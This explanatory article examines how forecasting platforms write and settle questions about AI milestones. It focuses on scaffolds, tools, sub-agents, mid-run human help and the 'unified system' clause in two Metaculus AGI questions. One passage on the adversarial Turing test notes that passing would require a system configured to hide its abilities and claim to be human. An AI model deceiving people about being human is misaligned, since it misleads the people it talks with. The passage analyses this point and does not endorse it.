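# How forecasting questions about AI milestones treat scaffolds, tools and systems made of several parts

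## What is a forecasting question about AI, and what parts can an AI system have?

Forecasting platforms are websites where people assign probabilities to future events and later find out how accurate they were. Many of the events concern artificial intelligence, such as when someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) or whether an AI will finish a certain video game by a certain year. Each forecast depends on written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. For AI, those rules have to account for the fact that what people call "an AI" is usually several pieces of software working together, sometimes with a person standing by.

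Four platforms matter most here. On Metaculus, forecasters state probabilities and are scored for accuracy, without trading. Manifold is a play-money market. Kalshi is an American exchange where people trade for dollars, and Polymarket is a market built on cryptocurrency.

### How a question works

A forecasting question has a title, usually some background, and *resolution criteria*, the written rules that decide how and when the question is *resolved*, or officially settled. The criteria take precedence over everything else on the page. On Metaculus, the background provides context, but the criteria prevail if the two conflict. Polymarket warns traders that a market's title describes the question while the rules determine the result. Someone who reads only a title such as "Will an AI beat this game by 2027?" therefore doesn't yet know what would count as a yes.

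Forecasting on a question starts on its open date and stops on its close date. The resolution date is when the platform expects to know the answer, and on Metaculus it is often only a guess.

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* ask question writers to define their terms, provide for edge cases and apply a test from the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant could say definitely whether its criteria had been met. One of the guidelines' examples of a question that does poorly on this test is whether an AI will show a goal that its human creators did not supply. A clairvoyant would still have to decide what counts as a goal.

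Most questions about AI milestones take one of two forms. A yes/no question asks whether an event will happen by a deadline. In a prediction market, a Yes share typically pays $1 if the event happens in time and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of roughly 30%. A date question asks when the event will happen, and forecasters spread their probability over a range of dates.

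Yes/no questions and date questions about the same milestone concern the same probability distribution. Let T be the date on which the criteria are first met, and let F(t) be the probability that T falls on or before date t. Forecasters answer a yes/no question with deadline d by giving one number, F(d), and a date question by giving all of F. The *community median* is the date m at which the platform's combined forecast gives F(m) = 1/2. If forecasters give the event a 30% chance by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the middle of 2029, the median is mid-2029, and a yes/no market with an end-of-2027 deadline should trade near 30 cents.

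A disputed rule affects the forms differently, though. If a stricter reading of the criteria delays T by eight months, the answer to the date question also moves by eight months, but the yes/no answer changes only if the deadline falls within those eight months.

Metaculus resolves a date question to the day the criteria were met, even if its staff decide much later. If a question specifies only a period, such as a month, it resolves to the midpoint by default. If the range has an open upper bound and the event has not happened by that date, the question resolves as later than the bound.

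### Who decides

Only administrators can resolve a question on Metaculus, and under its guidelines, question authors should not give that power to themselves or other users. For questions that might rank in the top 1% for impact, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, one or more named people whose judgement is decisive. Metaculus generally rejects questions that would take administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they are important enough to justify the work. For an AI milestone, finding out what software a demonstration used could easily take longer.

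The person who creates a market on Manifold normally resolves it and may use personal judgement. Moderators step in only in exceptional cases. Under Manifold's guidance, they may correct a result when everyone agrees that the creator got it wrong, but if the creator's reading is "defensible, even if poorly", they may comment but must not change the result. Traders in a Manifold market on AI are therefore betting partly on what its creator considers an AI to be.

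Kalshi settles its own markets by applying the rules in each contract to information from the source that the contract specifies, according to its help page *Market Outcomes*. Under the January 2025 version of its rulebook, the exchange can also pass a doubtful case to a three-member Outcome Review Committee, whose decision is final.

Polymarket lets outsiders decide how a question resolves. Anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and anyone else then has two hours to dispute it by posting the same amount. The first dispute leads to a second proposal. If someone disputes that one too, holders of the cryptocurrency UMA vote on the outcome. A disputed case takes four to six days.

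Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog column on prediction markets, explains that the jurors have money at stake, because those who vote for the losing side forfeit tokens to the winners. This gives each juror a reason to guess how the others will vote, and the natural guess is the correct answer. The column says that the system works most of the time, and that jurors practically always follow the recommendation when Polymarket's own staff make one.

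People who bet directly with each other have no platform to settle disputes. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured animal product for under $100. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts that near the deadline it was unclear what counted as "regularly", or even as a "restaurant", and the two ended up using an arbiter.

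### When the rules give no answer

Metaculus can end a question without an answer in two ways. It resolves a question as *Ambiguous* when the facts are unclear, because reports conflict or the expected source of data has disappeared. It *annuls* a question when the facts are clear but the question is flawed, because its criteria did not cover what happened or relied on an assumption that events overturned. Forecasters receive no score in either case. Before April 2023, Metaculus used "Ambiguous" for both.

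Suppose a question asks whether an AI will finish a video game. If a company announces that its AI has finished the game but publishes no recording, and reporters disagree about whether employees helped, the facts are unclear and the question is a candidate for Ambiguous. If a public livestream showed the whole attempt, including the use of a route-planning program, and people disagree only about whether the criteria allowed that program, annulment fits better. Disputes about the parts of an AI system will tend to be of this second kind, because people can agree on everything the software did and still disagree about whether it counts.

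Metaculus justifies these outcomes on grounds of fairness, and compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two careful readers reasonably interpret a question in different ways, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own. The combined forecast is also worse, because it averages answers to two different questions.

Administrators can sometimes fix a question while it is open. They are most willing to do so when the question is new, when its criteria contradict each other, or when a clarification adds detail without changing the meaning much. Anyone who first complains about the wording after the question has closed needs stronger evidence.

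Prediction markets have to settle traders' money even when the outcome is unclear. On Manifold, moderators and staff can resolve a market as "N/A", which cancels it and returns everyone's stake. Kalshi's rulebook allows the exchange to pay both sides at the last traded price when it cannot determine the outcome. Kalshi did this in February 2026, after it and Polymarket had both run markets on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform" at the Super Bowl, with about $57 million in trading between them. She danced and mouthed lyrics during the halftime show, without a microphone. According to the law firm Steptoe, Kalshi's terms excluded dancing without singing or playing an instrument, and it was not clear whether she had sung. Kalshi paid 26 cents to Yes and 74 cents to No. Cohen (2026) reported in *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B’s Super Bowl cameo was ambiguous* that Polymarket's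 market resolved Yes and that some traders disputed the result.

So two platforms can settle nearly the same question differently based on the same few minutes of television. Disputes can also involve much larger sums. Dina (2026) reports in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that a $345 million Polymarket market on peace with Iran was stuck in June 2026 over whether an interim agreement could count as "permanent".

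### The parts of an AI system

"An AI" is harder to define than "perform". For example, someone might ask an AI to play a long role-playing game, in which the player walks a character through towns and caves, fights battles and needs perhaps thirty hours to reach the end.

The central part of an AI system is the *model*, the trained network itself, which takes in text and images and outputs text. Given a screenshot of a game and asked for the next move, it might output "press up", but it cannot play the game alone, because other software has to carry out the move. The model also has no record of that move the next time it runs, unless other software supplies one.

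The software that closes this gap is a *scaffold* (some developers call it a harness). The simplest scaffold is a loop that takes a screenshot, sends it to the model with the instructions and a history of recent moves, reads the reply, presses the chosen button and starts again. When the history grows too long for the model to take in at once, the scaffold has the model condense it into notes and carries those forward. This loop is a *general scaffold*, meaning that it contains nothing made for the task being judged, so it could also operate a spreadsheet.

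A scaffold can also offer *tools*, which are programs the model can call. With a code interpreter, the model can write and run short programs. With a search engine, it might find a fan-written walkthrough. A pathfinder takes a map and a destination and returns the shortest route there.

A *task-specific scaffold* has aids made for this game. Its author might write code that reads the character's exact position from the game's memory, map every cave, add a line to the prompt about how ladders work, or build a solver for one notorious puzzle. Where a tool came from matters as much as what it does. A pathfinder that a person wrote for this game before play began is part of the task-specific scaffold, but an identical one that the model wrote in a code interpreter after getting lost is the model's own work.

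The main model can also hand part of the work to a *sub-agent*, another model instance with its own instructions. One sub-agent might plan battles while another checks the main model's plans for mistakes. Sub-agents can be copies of the same network or different networks, and either a person or the main model can write their instructions. Using them raises the question of whether the main model and its sub-agents count as one system or several. This matters for Metaculus's AGI questions, which require "a single unified software system" to meet all the criteria.

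The last part is human help given during the run, called a *mid-run intervention*. For example, a developer who has watched the character circle the same cave for two days may add a hint to the prompt or build a new tool, then let the attempt continue. The same hint would be part of the scaffold if it had been written before the start, but here the developer is responding to a failure they have just seen. Restarting a crashed program is also an intervention, though few people would count it against the AI.

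Now suppose the character gets out of the cave. Perhaps the model worked out the way from screenshots. Perhaps it named the exit and a pathfinder did the rest, or a sub-agent found the route, or the developer's hint gave it away. The screen looks the same in every case, and "the AI got out of the cave" is a natural description of all of them. The criteria have to specify which of these is on trial. Here is how one imaginary run would fare, in which a model finishes the game using a map and a pathfinder that a person built for that game beforehand, with nobody intervening along the way:

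| Wording of the criteria | Result |
|---|---|
| A model finishes the game using only a general scaffold | No |
| An AI system, with any software, finishes the game with no human input during the run | Yes |
| An AI finishes the game without human help | Disputed: a person built the map and the pathfinder, but before the run |

Most people would write the third wording first. The people resolving several markets on AI and Pokémon games had to decide whether runs that combined these parts counted.

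### Letter and spirit

Forecasters distinguish the *letter* of a question, the literal meaning of its criteria, from its *spirit*, what its author evidently wanted to measure. The two can conflict even when the criteria give a definite answer. Kalshi ran a market on how many people watched the 2025 Oscars, to be settled when a major news source published the viewing figures. According to Astral Codex Ten, the *New York Times* published a number within minutes of the ceremony, without calling it preliminary, and reported the next day that the true figure was higher. Kalshi kept the first number, which arguably followed the letter of the question because a major source had published it, but meant that traders who had correctly forecast the size of the audience lost.

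Platforms differ in how closely they follow a question's written text. Metaculus follows a reasonable interpretation of the text whenever it can, because the text is the only thing all its forecasters share. Question creators on Manifold know what they meant to ask and have more freedom to act on it. Polymarket can publish extra context after trading begins, but may not use it to change a question's fundamental intent.

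The wording of a question about an AI system can be too loose or too strict to test what the writer wants to know. Suppose the writer of the video-game question wanted to know whether models can plan over thirty hours of play, but required only that "an AI" finish the game. A run that relied on hand-made maps and solvers for most of the planning would count, but would tell the writer very little. Banning all game-specific code would disqualify a model that got lost and wrote its own pathfinder to get out, even though this is a fair example of the ability the writer hoped to detect.

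## What do Metaculus's two main AGI questions require, and what is still unmet?

When people cite a Metaculus date for AGI, they usually mean the community median of one of two questions. Anthony (2020) asked the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (question 3479), on 18 January 2020. The other, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) (question 5121), opened on 23 August 2020. Each lists four tests that a single AI system must be able to pass. Both questions were still open in a Metaculus listing from the second half of 2026, which gave medians of September 2027 for 3479 and November 2030 for 5121.

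The table shows the two questions' rules on tools, hardware, training data and repeated tries. The wording of 3479 comes from a March 2023 copy of Metaculus's text, which a news archive lists as Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020). For 5121, the table uses the fullest copy, a mirror of the question on another platform, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, and corrects it for one later edit.

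| Test | Tools and hardware | Training data | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3479: Turing test of the Loebner Silver type | No rule | No rule | Must pass "reliably" |
| 3479: Winograd schemas, 90% | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| 3479: SAT mathematics, 75th percentile | Images of the exam pages are the only input | Fewer than ten SAT exams | No rule |
| 3479: Montezuma's Revenge, all 24 rooms | Visual input and standard controls only | Under 100 hours of play | Any number within the 100 hours |
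| 5121: two-hour adversarial Turing test | Participants may send text, images and audio | No rule | One demonstration is enough |
| 5121: assembling a model car | Robot hardware and written instructions allowed | No rule | One demonstration is enough |
| 5121: MMLU knowledge test, 90% on average | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| 5121: APPS programming test, 90% | No rule | No rule | One answer per problem |

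Most of the cells about tools and training data contain no rule. In 2020, few people expected a language model to come with a search engine, a code interpreter and sub-agents.

### One system for every test

Both questions define an AI system as "a single unified software system", so a question resolves only if one system passes all of its tests. Finding a different system to pass each test would be much easier, but it would not be enough.

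The criteria require the system to be "unified". For example, it should be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, or to report its progress and name objects while it plays the game or builds the car. This requirement is meant to exclude a system "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks like the above", not to add a test of introspection.

The clause clearly excludes a program that sends exam pages to a language model and Atari screens to a separate game-playing network, with nothing shared between them. It applies much less clearly to a language model that calls the game-playing network as a tool and describes what it is doing, and forecasters disagree about such systems.

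### What 3479 requires

Question 3479 describes its four tests as "easily completable by a typical college-educated human".

In a Turing test, a judge converses in writing with a hidden person and a hidden program and tries to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that no longer runs, reserved a silver medal for the first program to pass a text-only version, but no program ever won it. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) resolved as Ambiguous in March 2025. Question 3479 doesn't depend on the contest still running, because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win the medal.

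The drawback of that flexibility is that 3479 doesn't fix the length of the conversations, the number of judges or how many of them the program must fool. Suppose judges can pick out a program 60% of the time. In a test of 20 conversations, chance typically moves the result by about 11 percentage points, so the same program could easily look indistinguishable from a person. The word "reliably" suggests a larger test, but whoever resolves the question has to decide how large.

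The Turing-test condition also doesn't restrict how people prepare the program. A developer could write a task-specific scaffold, such as a prompt instructing the model to type in lower case, make spelling mistakes and pretend to be a bored student.

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that common sense can settle. In "the lorry couldn't get under the bridge because it was too low", the word "it" means the bridge, but changing "low" to "tall" makes "it" mean the lorry. The system must score at least 90% on a robust set of these problems, such as the WinoGrande dataset, on which people also score at least 90%. This condition allows developers to train a model on thousands of similar sentences.

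The SAT is an American university entrance exam. The system has to reach the 75th percentile of that year's students on the full mathematics section of an exam from roughly 2015 to 2020, which meant a score of 600 in 2016. It must work from images of the pages, so a person can't type the problems out for it. The criteria don't mention calculators or code interpreters, although students then had to do part of the section without a calculator.

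Only the SAT condition explicitly limits examples in the training data. A model must have trained on fewer than ten SAT exams, although other mathematics problems are allowed if they are "arguably distinct". In 2020 this was a sensible guard against memorisation. Developers now train models on enormous amounts of text from the web, where practice exams are common, and they rarely publish what they used. In the comments on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a trader doubted that anyone would remove SAT questions from a training run "just to satisfy some Metaculus criteria". Read literally, the limit could disqualify a model that gets every problem right. It also covers only training data, so a system could use a search engine to find a hundred SAT exams during the test without exceeding it.

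The last test is Montezuma's Revenge, a 1980s video game in which the player guides an explorer through an underground maze of traps and locked doors. Many AI systems learn games by trial and error, repeating whatever raised the score. In this game, a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring anything, so a program pressing buttons at random has almost nothing to learn from.

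To satisfy question 3479, a system must learn the game and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play. An Atari console draws 60 frames a second, so the limit is 100 × 3,600 × 60 = 21.6 million frames. The word "equivalent" presumably means that a hundred copies playing for an hour each would reach that limit.

The system may use only visual input and the standard controls. This rules out a scaffold that reads the explorer's position from the game's memory, but the condition doesn't ban a pathfinder that works from the screen, or notes about earlier attempts. It also doesn't restrict a model's training data. A language model's training data probably included walkthroughs of this game, so the model may start with information about where the keys are. Whoever wrote the condition seems to have assumed that the system would start with no knowledge of the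 game.

### What 5121 requires

Question 5121 raises the standard from what a typical graduate can do easily to what "at least some humans" can do.

The Turing test in 5121 lasts two hours, and participants can exchange text, images and audio files. The test is adversarial, meaning that the judges know they are looking for a computer and ask hard questions to expose it. As in 3479, the system must pass "reliably", but in 5121 a single demonstration is enough if Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed. The question could therefore resolve on much less evidence than "reliably" implies.

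A capable system might still fail the Turing test, because passing depends on a willingness to impersonate a person as well as the ability to hold a conversation. An ordinary commercial assistant would give itself away if a judge asked how to make a chemical weapon and it refused with a recognisable lecture, or if it took four seconds to give an answer that would take a person an hour. Passing would require somebody to build or configure a system that hides its abilities and claims to be human, and the companies with the best models have little reason to do that.

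For the robotics test, the system must autonomously assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions. The criteria link to assembly guides from De Agostini, a publisher that sells such kits. They allow the system to be "equipped with appropriate actuators", which clearly permits robot arms, but they don't specify what software may come with the arms. A robot normally has a controller that turns an instruction such as "insert the axle" into motor movements, and that controller may itself be a neural network. A language model directing the controller could pass if the controller counts as equipment, but the unity clause might exclude the combined system if the controller counts as a specialised sub-system.

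The condition also has no time limit and requires only one success, no matter how many attempts fail. Developers could even train the system on the same kit.

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects, from law to physics. Question 5121 requires an average score of at least 90% on it. The MMLU questions and answers are public, so a system with a search engine might look them up. Question 5121 also sets no limit on MMLU training data comparable to the one for the SAT.

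In the APPS condition, the system writes programs to solve problems like those in software job interviews. It must reach 90% "top-1 strict accuracy", where "strict" means that a program must pass every test case and "top-1" means that only one answer per problem counts. The criteria contrast this with top-k accuracy, where a model produces k answers and the best one counts. If a model has a 60% chance of solving each problem on each try, and the tries are independent, its expected score rises from 60% with one try to 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% with three.

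A scaffold might get three programs from the model, run them on made-up examples, and submit whichever does best. Under a rule about the *system*, this would look like top-1, because the scaffold submits one answer. But the criteria define top-k by the number of "outputs from the model", and the model produced three. People who work with AI agents would probably see the internal testing as ordinary debugging. The text supports either reading, so a model that debugs its own work could pass the 90% threshold under only one of them.

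### Demonstrations, statements and committees

Question 5121 can resolve in three ways, whichever comes first. Someone can directly demonstrate one system meeting all the conditions. The developers can make a "confident credible statement" that an existing system can meet them. Or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses can decide by majority vote that a system qualifies.

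Question 3479 has the first two routes and a similar panel, but that panel votes only "in case of contention", when somebody has already put forward a system and others dispute it. Under 5121, the committee could in principle declare that a system qualifies without any demonstration or statement from its developers.

These panels are hard to reconcile with Metaculus's current rule that only administrators resolve questions. If a serious candidate appeared, Metaculus would have to choose between convening the panel described in the question and letting its own staff decide.

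Developers can resolve either question without running every test by stating that the system is "able" to pass, but the statement must address the question's criteria. After OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that "for me personally" he thought they were there. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, points out that neither man specified a definition, test or threshold. It is therefore hard to read either remark as a statement that Astra could fool a judge for two hours or assemble a model Ferrari. Huang's company also did not build Astra.

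Whichever route applies, the resolution date is the day somebody first publicly described the system "and its capabilities". The text leaves some doubt about which date counts if a company released a system one year and a hobbyist showed the next year that it could finish the game.

### How Metaculus changed the text

Question 3479 was originally about "artificial general intelligence". An old Metaculus web address for it contains the phrase, and people who quoted the definition in online discussions in 2020, apparently while 5121 was still in draft, copied it as "an artificial general intelligence". By March 2023 the title referred to "weakly general AI" and the definition only to an "AI system". Metaculus doesn't seem to have published a reason for the change, but a likely one is that readers kept taking the headline at face value. Commenters in the 2020 discussions had already complained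 that the conditions were much weaker than what most people meant by AGI, and that Metaculus should do more to make its headlines match its specifications.

In March 2023, the question still had a ten-exam limit on SAT training data, and forecasters were still arguing in 2024 that the limit made its short timelines unreasonable.

The criteria for question 5121 also changed after forecasting began. The question opened in August 2020, before the papers that introduced MMLU (September 2020) and APPS (2021) came out, so the earliest forecasters can't have been predicting performance on either test in its published form.

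Between February 2025 and February 2026, Metaculus made the MMLU condition easier by dropping the requirement of at least 75% on every subject and keeping the 90% average. A blog post of 4 February 2025, archived by Longterm Wiki, quotes the 75% minimum. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, which preserves the page as it stood on 26 February 2026, gives only the 90% average, as does its *Metaculus AGI Question* from 15 March.

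With 57 subjects of equal weight, one bad result hardly affects the average. A system that scored zero in one subject would need to average only about 91.6% (57 × 90 / 56) in the others to reach 90% overall. That system would pass under the new rule, though it would have failed under the old one. This edit has no known explanation either. One possible motive is errors in the answer key, because if more than a quarter of the official answers in a subject were wrong, even a system that answered every question correctly would fall below the floor. Manifold's mirror market is supposed to resolve by the same criteria as Metaculus, but its page reproduces the version with the floor. A trader who reads only that page could be betting on a stricter rule than the one that will apply.

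### Have language models passed the Turing test?

Whether models pass the Turing test depends on the version used. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay arguing against building AGI, accepts in its updated text that models now routinely pass "in some forms", both in formal studies and informally. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) cites a study titled *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. In a three-party test, the judge questions a person and a program and has to decide which is the person. This is closer to Turing's proposal than a chat with a single unknown partner.

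A longer conversation is harder for the machine. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) used three players and set no time limit, because earlier studies might have ended games before the judges had enough evidence. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo did not pass. The paper presents this result as a challenge to earlier claims of success, and brief tests do seem to overstate the machine's ability. But GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023. The paper suggested waiting for several further generations of models before repeating the experiment, and those have since arrived, so its result is weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

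*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) compared the same models in a simple test and an enhanced one. In the simple test, a person chats briefly with one candidate and guesses whether it is an AI. The paper concludes that researchers should make the test more demanding rather than abandon it. It proposes, among other changes, that the human participant could be an expert, such as a programmer. That would make the test harder for a model that passes only by being vague and chatty.

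The Turing test condition in 3479 is probably within reach of current systems, and some forecasters think that models met it long ago. Metaculus has been slower to reach that conclusion. Question 3479 links to Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, which in December 2024 was closed to forecasts and awaiting resolution, with the community forecast at 60%. It is harder to judge whether current systems could pass the two-hour adversarial test in 5121, because no published study reproduces its length, its hostile judges and its exchange of images and audio. The median forecast on a similar question, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), was May 2029 as of October 2025.

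For GPT-6 Astra, the AGI Society could list only evidence from earlier GPT models. That evidence is a reasonable guide to what Astra can do, but it isn't a demonstration by Astra itself.

### Montezuma's Revenge and the limits of a high score

Judging by scores alone, AI could seem to have mastered this game before 3479 opened. In 2018 Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber AI Labs announced Go-Explore, a method that scored far higher than earlier ones. Whenever the program reaches somewhere new, it saves the exact state of the simulated console. Later it picks a promising place from this archive, loads the saved state, and makes more or less random moves from there to find new places. Once it has found good routes, a second stage trains a network to follow them from the start of the game, with some randomness added so that the network can't just replay a memorised sequence of button presses.

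The game's main difficulty is that a player who dies in the tenth room has to get through the first nine again. Go-Explore avoids this by loading a saved state, so it can practise the tenth room for as long as it needs. Loading isn't one of the "standard controls", so this way of learning appears to break the rule in 3479, even though the finished network plays with ordinary button presses. In 2021 the researchers published a variant that trains a network to walk back to earlier places instead of loading them.

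Knowledge of the game also helped. Go-Explore has to decide when two screens show the same place. Its basic version shrinks each screen to a coarse grey thumbnail and compares the thumbnails. A stronger version uses code that people wrote for this game to extract the explorer's position, the room, the level and the keys in hand. Go-Explore averaged about 43,000 points without that code and over 650,000 with it. The code works from the pixels, so it arguably satisfies "just visual inputs", although it is plainly a task-specific scaffold.

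In February 2021, Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model* (2021) asked what the best score without such domain knowledge would be two years later. The community median was 1.08 million points, about 25 times the actual result of 43,791. Forecasters apparently expected general methods to catch up soon with the hand-assisted ones, or expected someone to care enough to make the attempt.

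None of this satisfies question 3479, which allows only 100 hours of play, or 21.6 million frames. Go-Explore used billions of frames. DeepMind's Agent57 has a similar problem. In *Atari early*, Grace (2020) reported that Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on all 57 Atari games in the usual benchmark, and thought this was probably enough to settle a prediction from a 2016 survey of AI researchers. But the baseline is a score, which a system can beat without visiting all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge or learning within 100 hours. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) sets a far stricter limit of 30 minutes, and was also open in November 2025.

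In Montezuma's Revenge, a language model doesn't need millions of frames to learn that skulls are dangerous and keys open doors, but it may struggle to see where the explorer is standing or to time a jump. In early 2025, *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* informally tested this with OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser by looking at the screen and clicking. Instead of the real game, the test used a simple platform game, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, of similar "abstract complexity" to the first level. Its graphics were adjusted so that Operator could recognise what was on the screen.

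Operator had to move a black square up a ladder to a green circle. It worked out which objects were hazards and how to use a poorly explained grappling tool, then got stuck on the ladder. After seven minutes it asked whether to try something else. The author told it that it couldn't grapple between levels and that it had fallen off the ladder. Finally, the author explained that it was moving when it pressed "up" but couldn't see its progress. After this last hint, Operator won in 32 seconds.

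The essay concludes that the condition is now met "per its original intention", because Operator could explore an unfamiliar setting, correct its mistakes and change its strategy. But it acknowledges that the real game's visual and motor demands seemed far beyond Operator.

That argument about the spirit of the question is reasonable if the question was meant to test exploration and planning. It is less convincing if the question was meant to test whether a system can learn to act in a world it has to see for itself, as the wording about visual input and standard controls suggests. The trial also had one small level instead of 24 rooms, and the author intervened during the run with hints that supplied exactly the information Operator couldn't get from the images.

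The essay goes further and suggests that all of question 3479 has been "resolved in spirit" since 2020 because of GPT-3 and Agent57. GPT-3 was a language model and Agent57 was a separate system that played Atari games, and the unity clause was written to exclude such combinations.

A convincing run on the real game would need a record of the inputs and controls, a list of the rooms reached, and a count of all play that went into it, including failed attempts. By early 2026, people watching question 3479 talked about the Atari condition more than any other. On 14 February, according to Blockchain News, the management professor Ethan Mollick posted that only the Atari test remained.

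### What is still missing

The other written tests are no longer a serious measure of what AI can do. The essay *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* described the SAT and WinoGrande as saturated in early 2025, and *Keep the Future Human* puts recent models at about 90% on MMLU, the threshold in question 5121. GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, so it could easily score 600 on the SAT. Only the training-data limit in the SAT condition remains in doubt.

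WinoGrande, the SAT, MMLU and APPS have become so easy that there is little reason to run them. For Astra, the AGI Society lists results from newer and harder tests of mathematics, computer use and programming, but none from these four. Even a question about a single test can stay open in this situation. Metaculus' *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions* (2020), which concerns only MMLU, was still open in July 2025, the month of its community median.

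The model car is the clearest unmet requirement in question 5121. According to the AGI Society, developers and outside testers have evaluated Astra in areas from browsing to cybersecurity, but not in robotics. No developer is known to have shown a single system building this kit, or a comparable one, and also passing the other three tests. A robotics company might well build the car first with a system that can't hold a two-hour conversation, which would leave the question open.

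A company would gain little from a full attempt at either question beyond settling an argument on a forecasting site. For 3479, it would have to recruit judges, run an old Atari game for up to 100 hours, give an obsolete pronoun test and audit the training data, all with the same system. For 5121, it would also need robot arms and a box of car parts.

Results from different systems can't be combined to meet the remaining requirements, so one model's Turing test can't be added to another's Atari run. The AGI Society makes the same point about mathematics. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the company's proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and Astra then formalised and checked that proof. It would therefore be wrong to credit Astra with the discovery.

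A trader on Manifold asked the creator of the "weak AGI" market what would happen if nobody ever ran the Loebner-type test but experts believed that a system would pass. The creator replied that he would go by his own view and that of most industry experts. This lets the market close without a test, but traders are then betting on opinions about a system instead of its test result. The creator expected weak AGI in time but bet No because he doubted that the experts would recognise it.

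Metaculus has kept to the written conditions. Its administrators are not known to have ruled that any system meets or fails a condition of either question. Question 3479 had 617 comments in Metaculus's June 2026 listing and 682 in the later one.

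## Which AI systems made of several parts count as "unified"?

Nobody has yet had to apply the unity clause to a real candidate, so forecasters have to guess how it would apply, and some bet on their guesses. In Manifold's market on "weak AGI" by the end of 2025, one trader bet 500 units of play money on No, citing Montezuma's Revenge and the "unified system" requirement.

The clause has three plausible readings. On the *architectural* reading, a system is unified if a single network does everything, with no part that could run separately. On the *reporting* reading, it is unified if it can explain its answers and describe what it is doing while it plays the game or builds the car. On the *generality* reading, it is unified if it works on many problems and isn't a set of specialised parts joined to pass these particular tests.

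### The wording behind each reading

The architectural reading rests on the word "single" and on the rejection of "a set of sub-systems", but the rest of the wording counts against it. Both questions define an AI system as a "software system", which can contain any number of programs, rather than as a network or a model. They also require the system to be "integrated enough", but a single network would have no parts to integrate.

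The reporting reading is the strongest candidate for the official definition, because the sentence that begins "By 'unified' we mean" describes reports. But that sentence gives the reports only as examples, and the next sentence in Our World in Data's copy of question 3479 adds that they are "not really meant to be an additional capability of 'introspection'".

Because of that disclaimer, a resolver needs only a rough explanation as a sign of integration. If the part that talks has no connection to the part that plays, it can only guess where the explorer is. If explaining were a test in its own right, someone would have to check that the explanation matched the computation inside the network, which nobody can do reliably for a large model.

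The clause is easy to over-interpret. The creator of another Manifold market, on the exact year in which AGI arrives, summarised it as requiring that one system do everything and "fully explain itself". The creator added the word "fully", which would make the clause much stricter.

The generality reading is based on the end of the clause, which contrasts sub-systems "specialized to tasks like the above" with "a single system applicable to many problems". This reading best fits the apparent purpose of the questions, since their titles refer to a general system. The criteria don't specify how many problems count as "many" or how to check.

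The contrast at the end of the clause also combines two differences, the number of parts and how general they are. A system of several specialised parts is unacceptable, while a single general system is acceptable. This leaves no clear rule for a single specialised network or for a system of several parts that are each general. The word "simply" in "not simply be cobbled together" adds to the uncertainty, because it implies that a system with parts can be acceptable if it is more than a cobbled-together set.

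### Seven hard cases

The table applies each reading separately to seven kinds of system. Fine-tuning, in the third row, means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

| System | Architectural | Reporting | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A router that sends each test to a separate specialist model | Fails | Fails, unless the model that talks can follow the others' work | Fails |
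| A mixture-of-experts network | Passes | Passes | Passes if its training was broad |
| One model fine-tuned on the listed tests | Passes | Passes if it can still converse | Disputed |
| A model that calls a game-playing program made by people | Fails | Passes if the model can follow the game | Fails |
| A model that wrote or trained the game-playing program itself | Fails | Passes if the model can follow the game | Passes, with complications |
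| A language model directing a separate robot controller | Fails | Passes if the model can see the work | Passes if the controller can do many jobs |
| A large team of copies of one model | Unclear: one network, many instances | Passes if the copies share their records | Passes, unless people have specialised the copies |

The router, which sends exam pages to one model and Atari screens to another, is the clearest failure. Its developer could try to satisfy the reporting reading by also showing the Atari screens to a language model, which could then report that the explorer has picked up a key and is heading for a ladder. The language model would be describing a game that another model was playing, but this might be enough on the reporting reading, because the clause isn't meant to require introspection. That is a good reason not to use the reporting reading alone, since the system would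 still be the kind of assembly that the clause was meant to exclude.

A mixture-of-experts network sounds similar but works differently. Some of its layers contain many blocks, called experts, and a small learned component activates only a few of them for each piece of the input. Developers train all the experts together, and training determines which expert handles what. Developers don't build one expert for exams and another for Atari, and an expert can't do anything useful by itself. A strict reader who counted the experts as parts would have to say that almost every network has parts.

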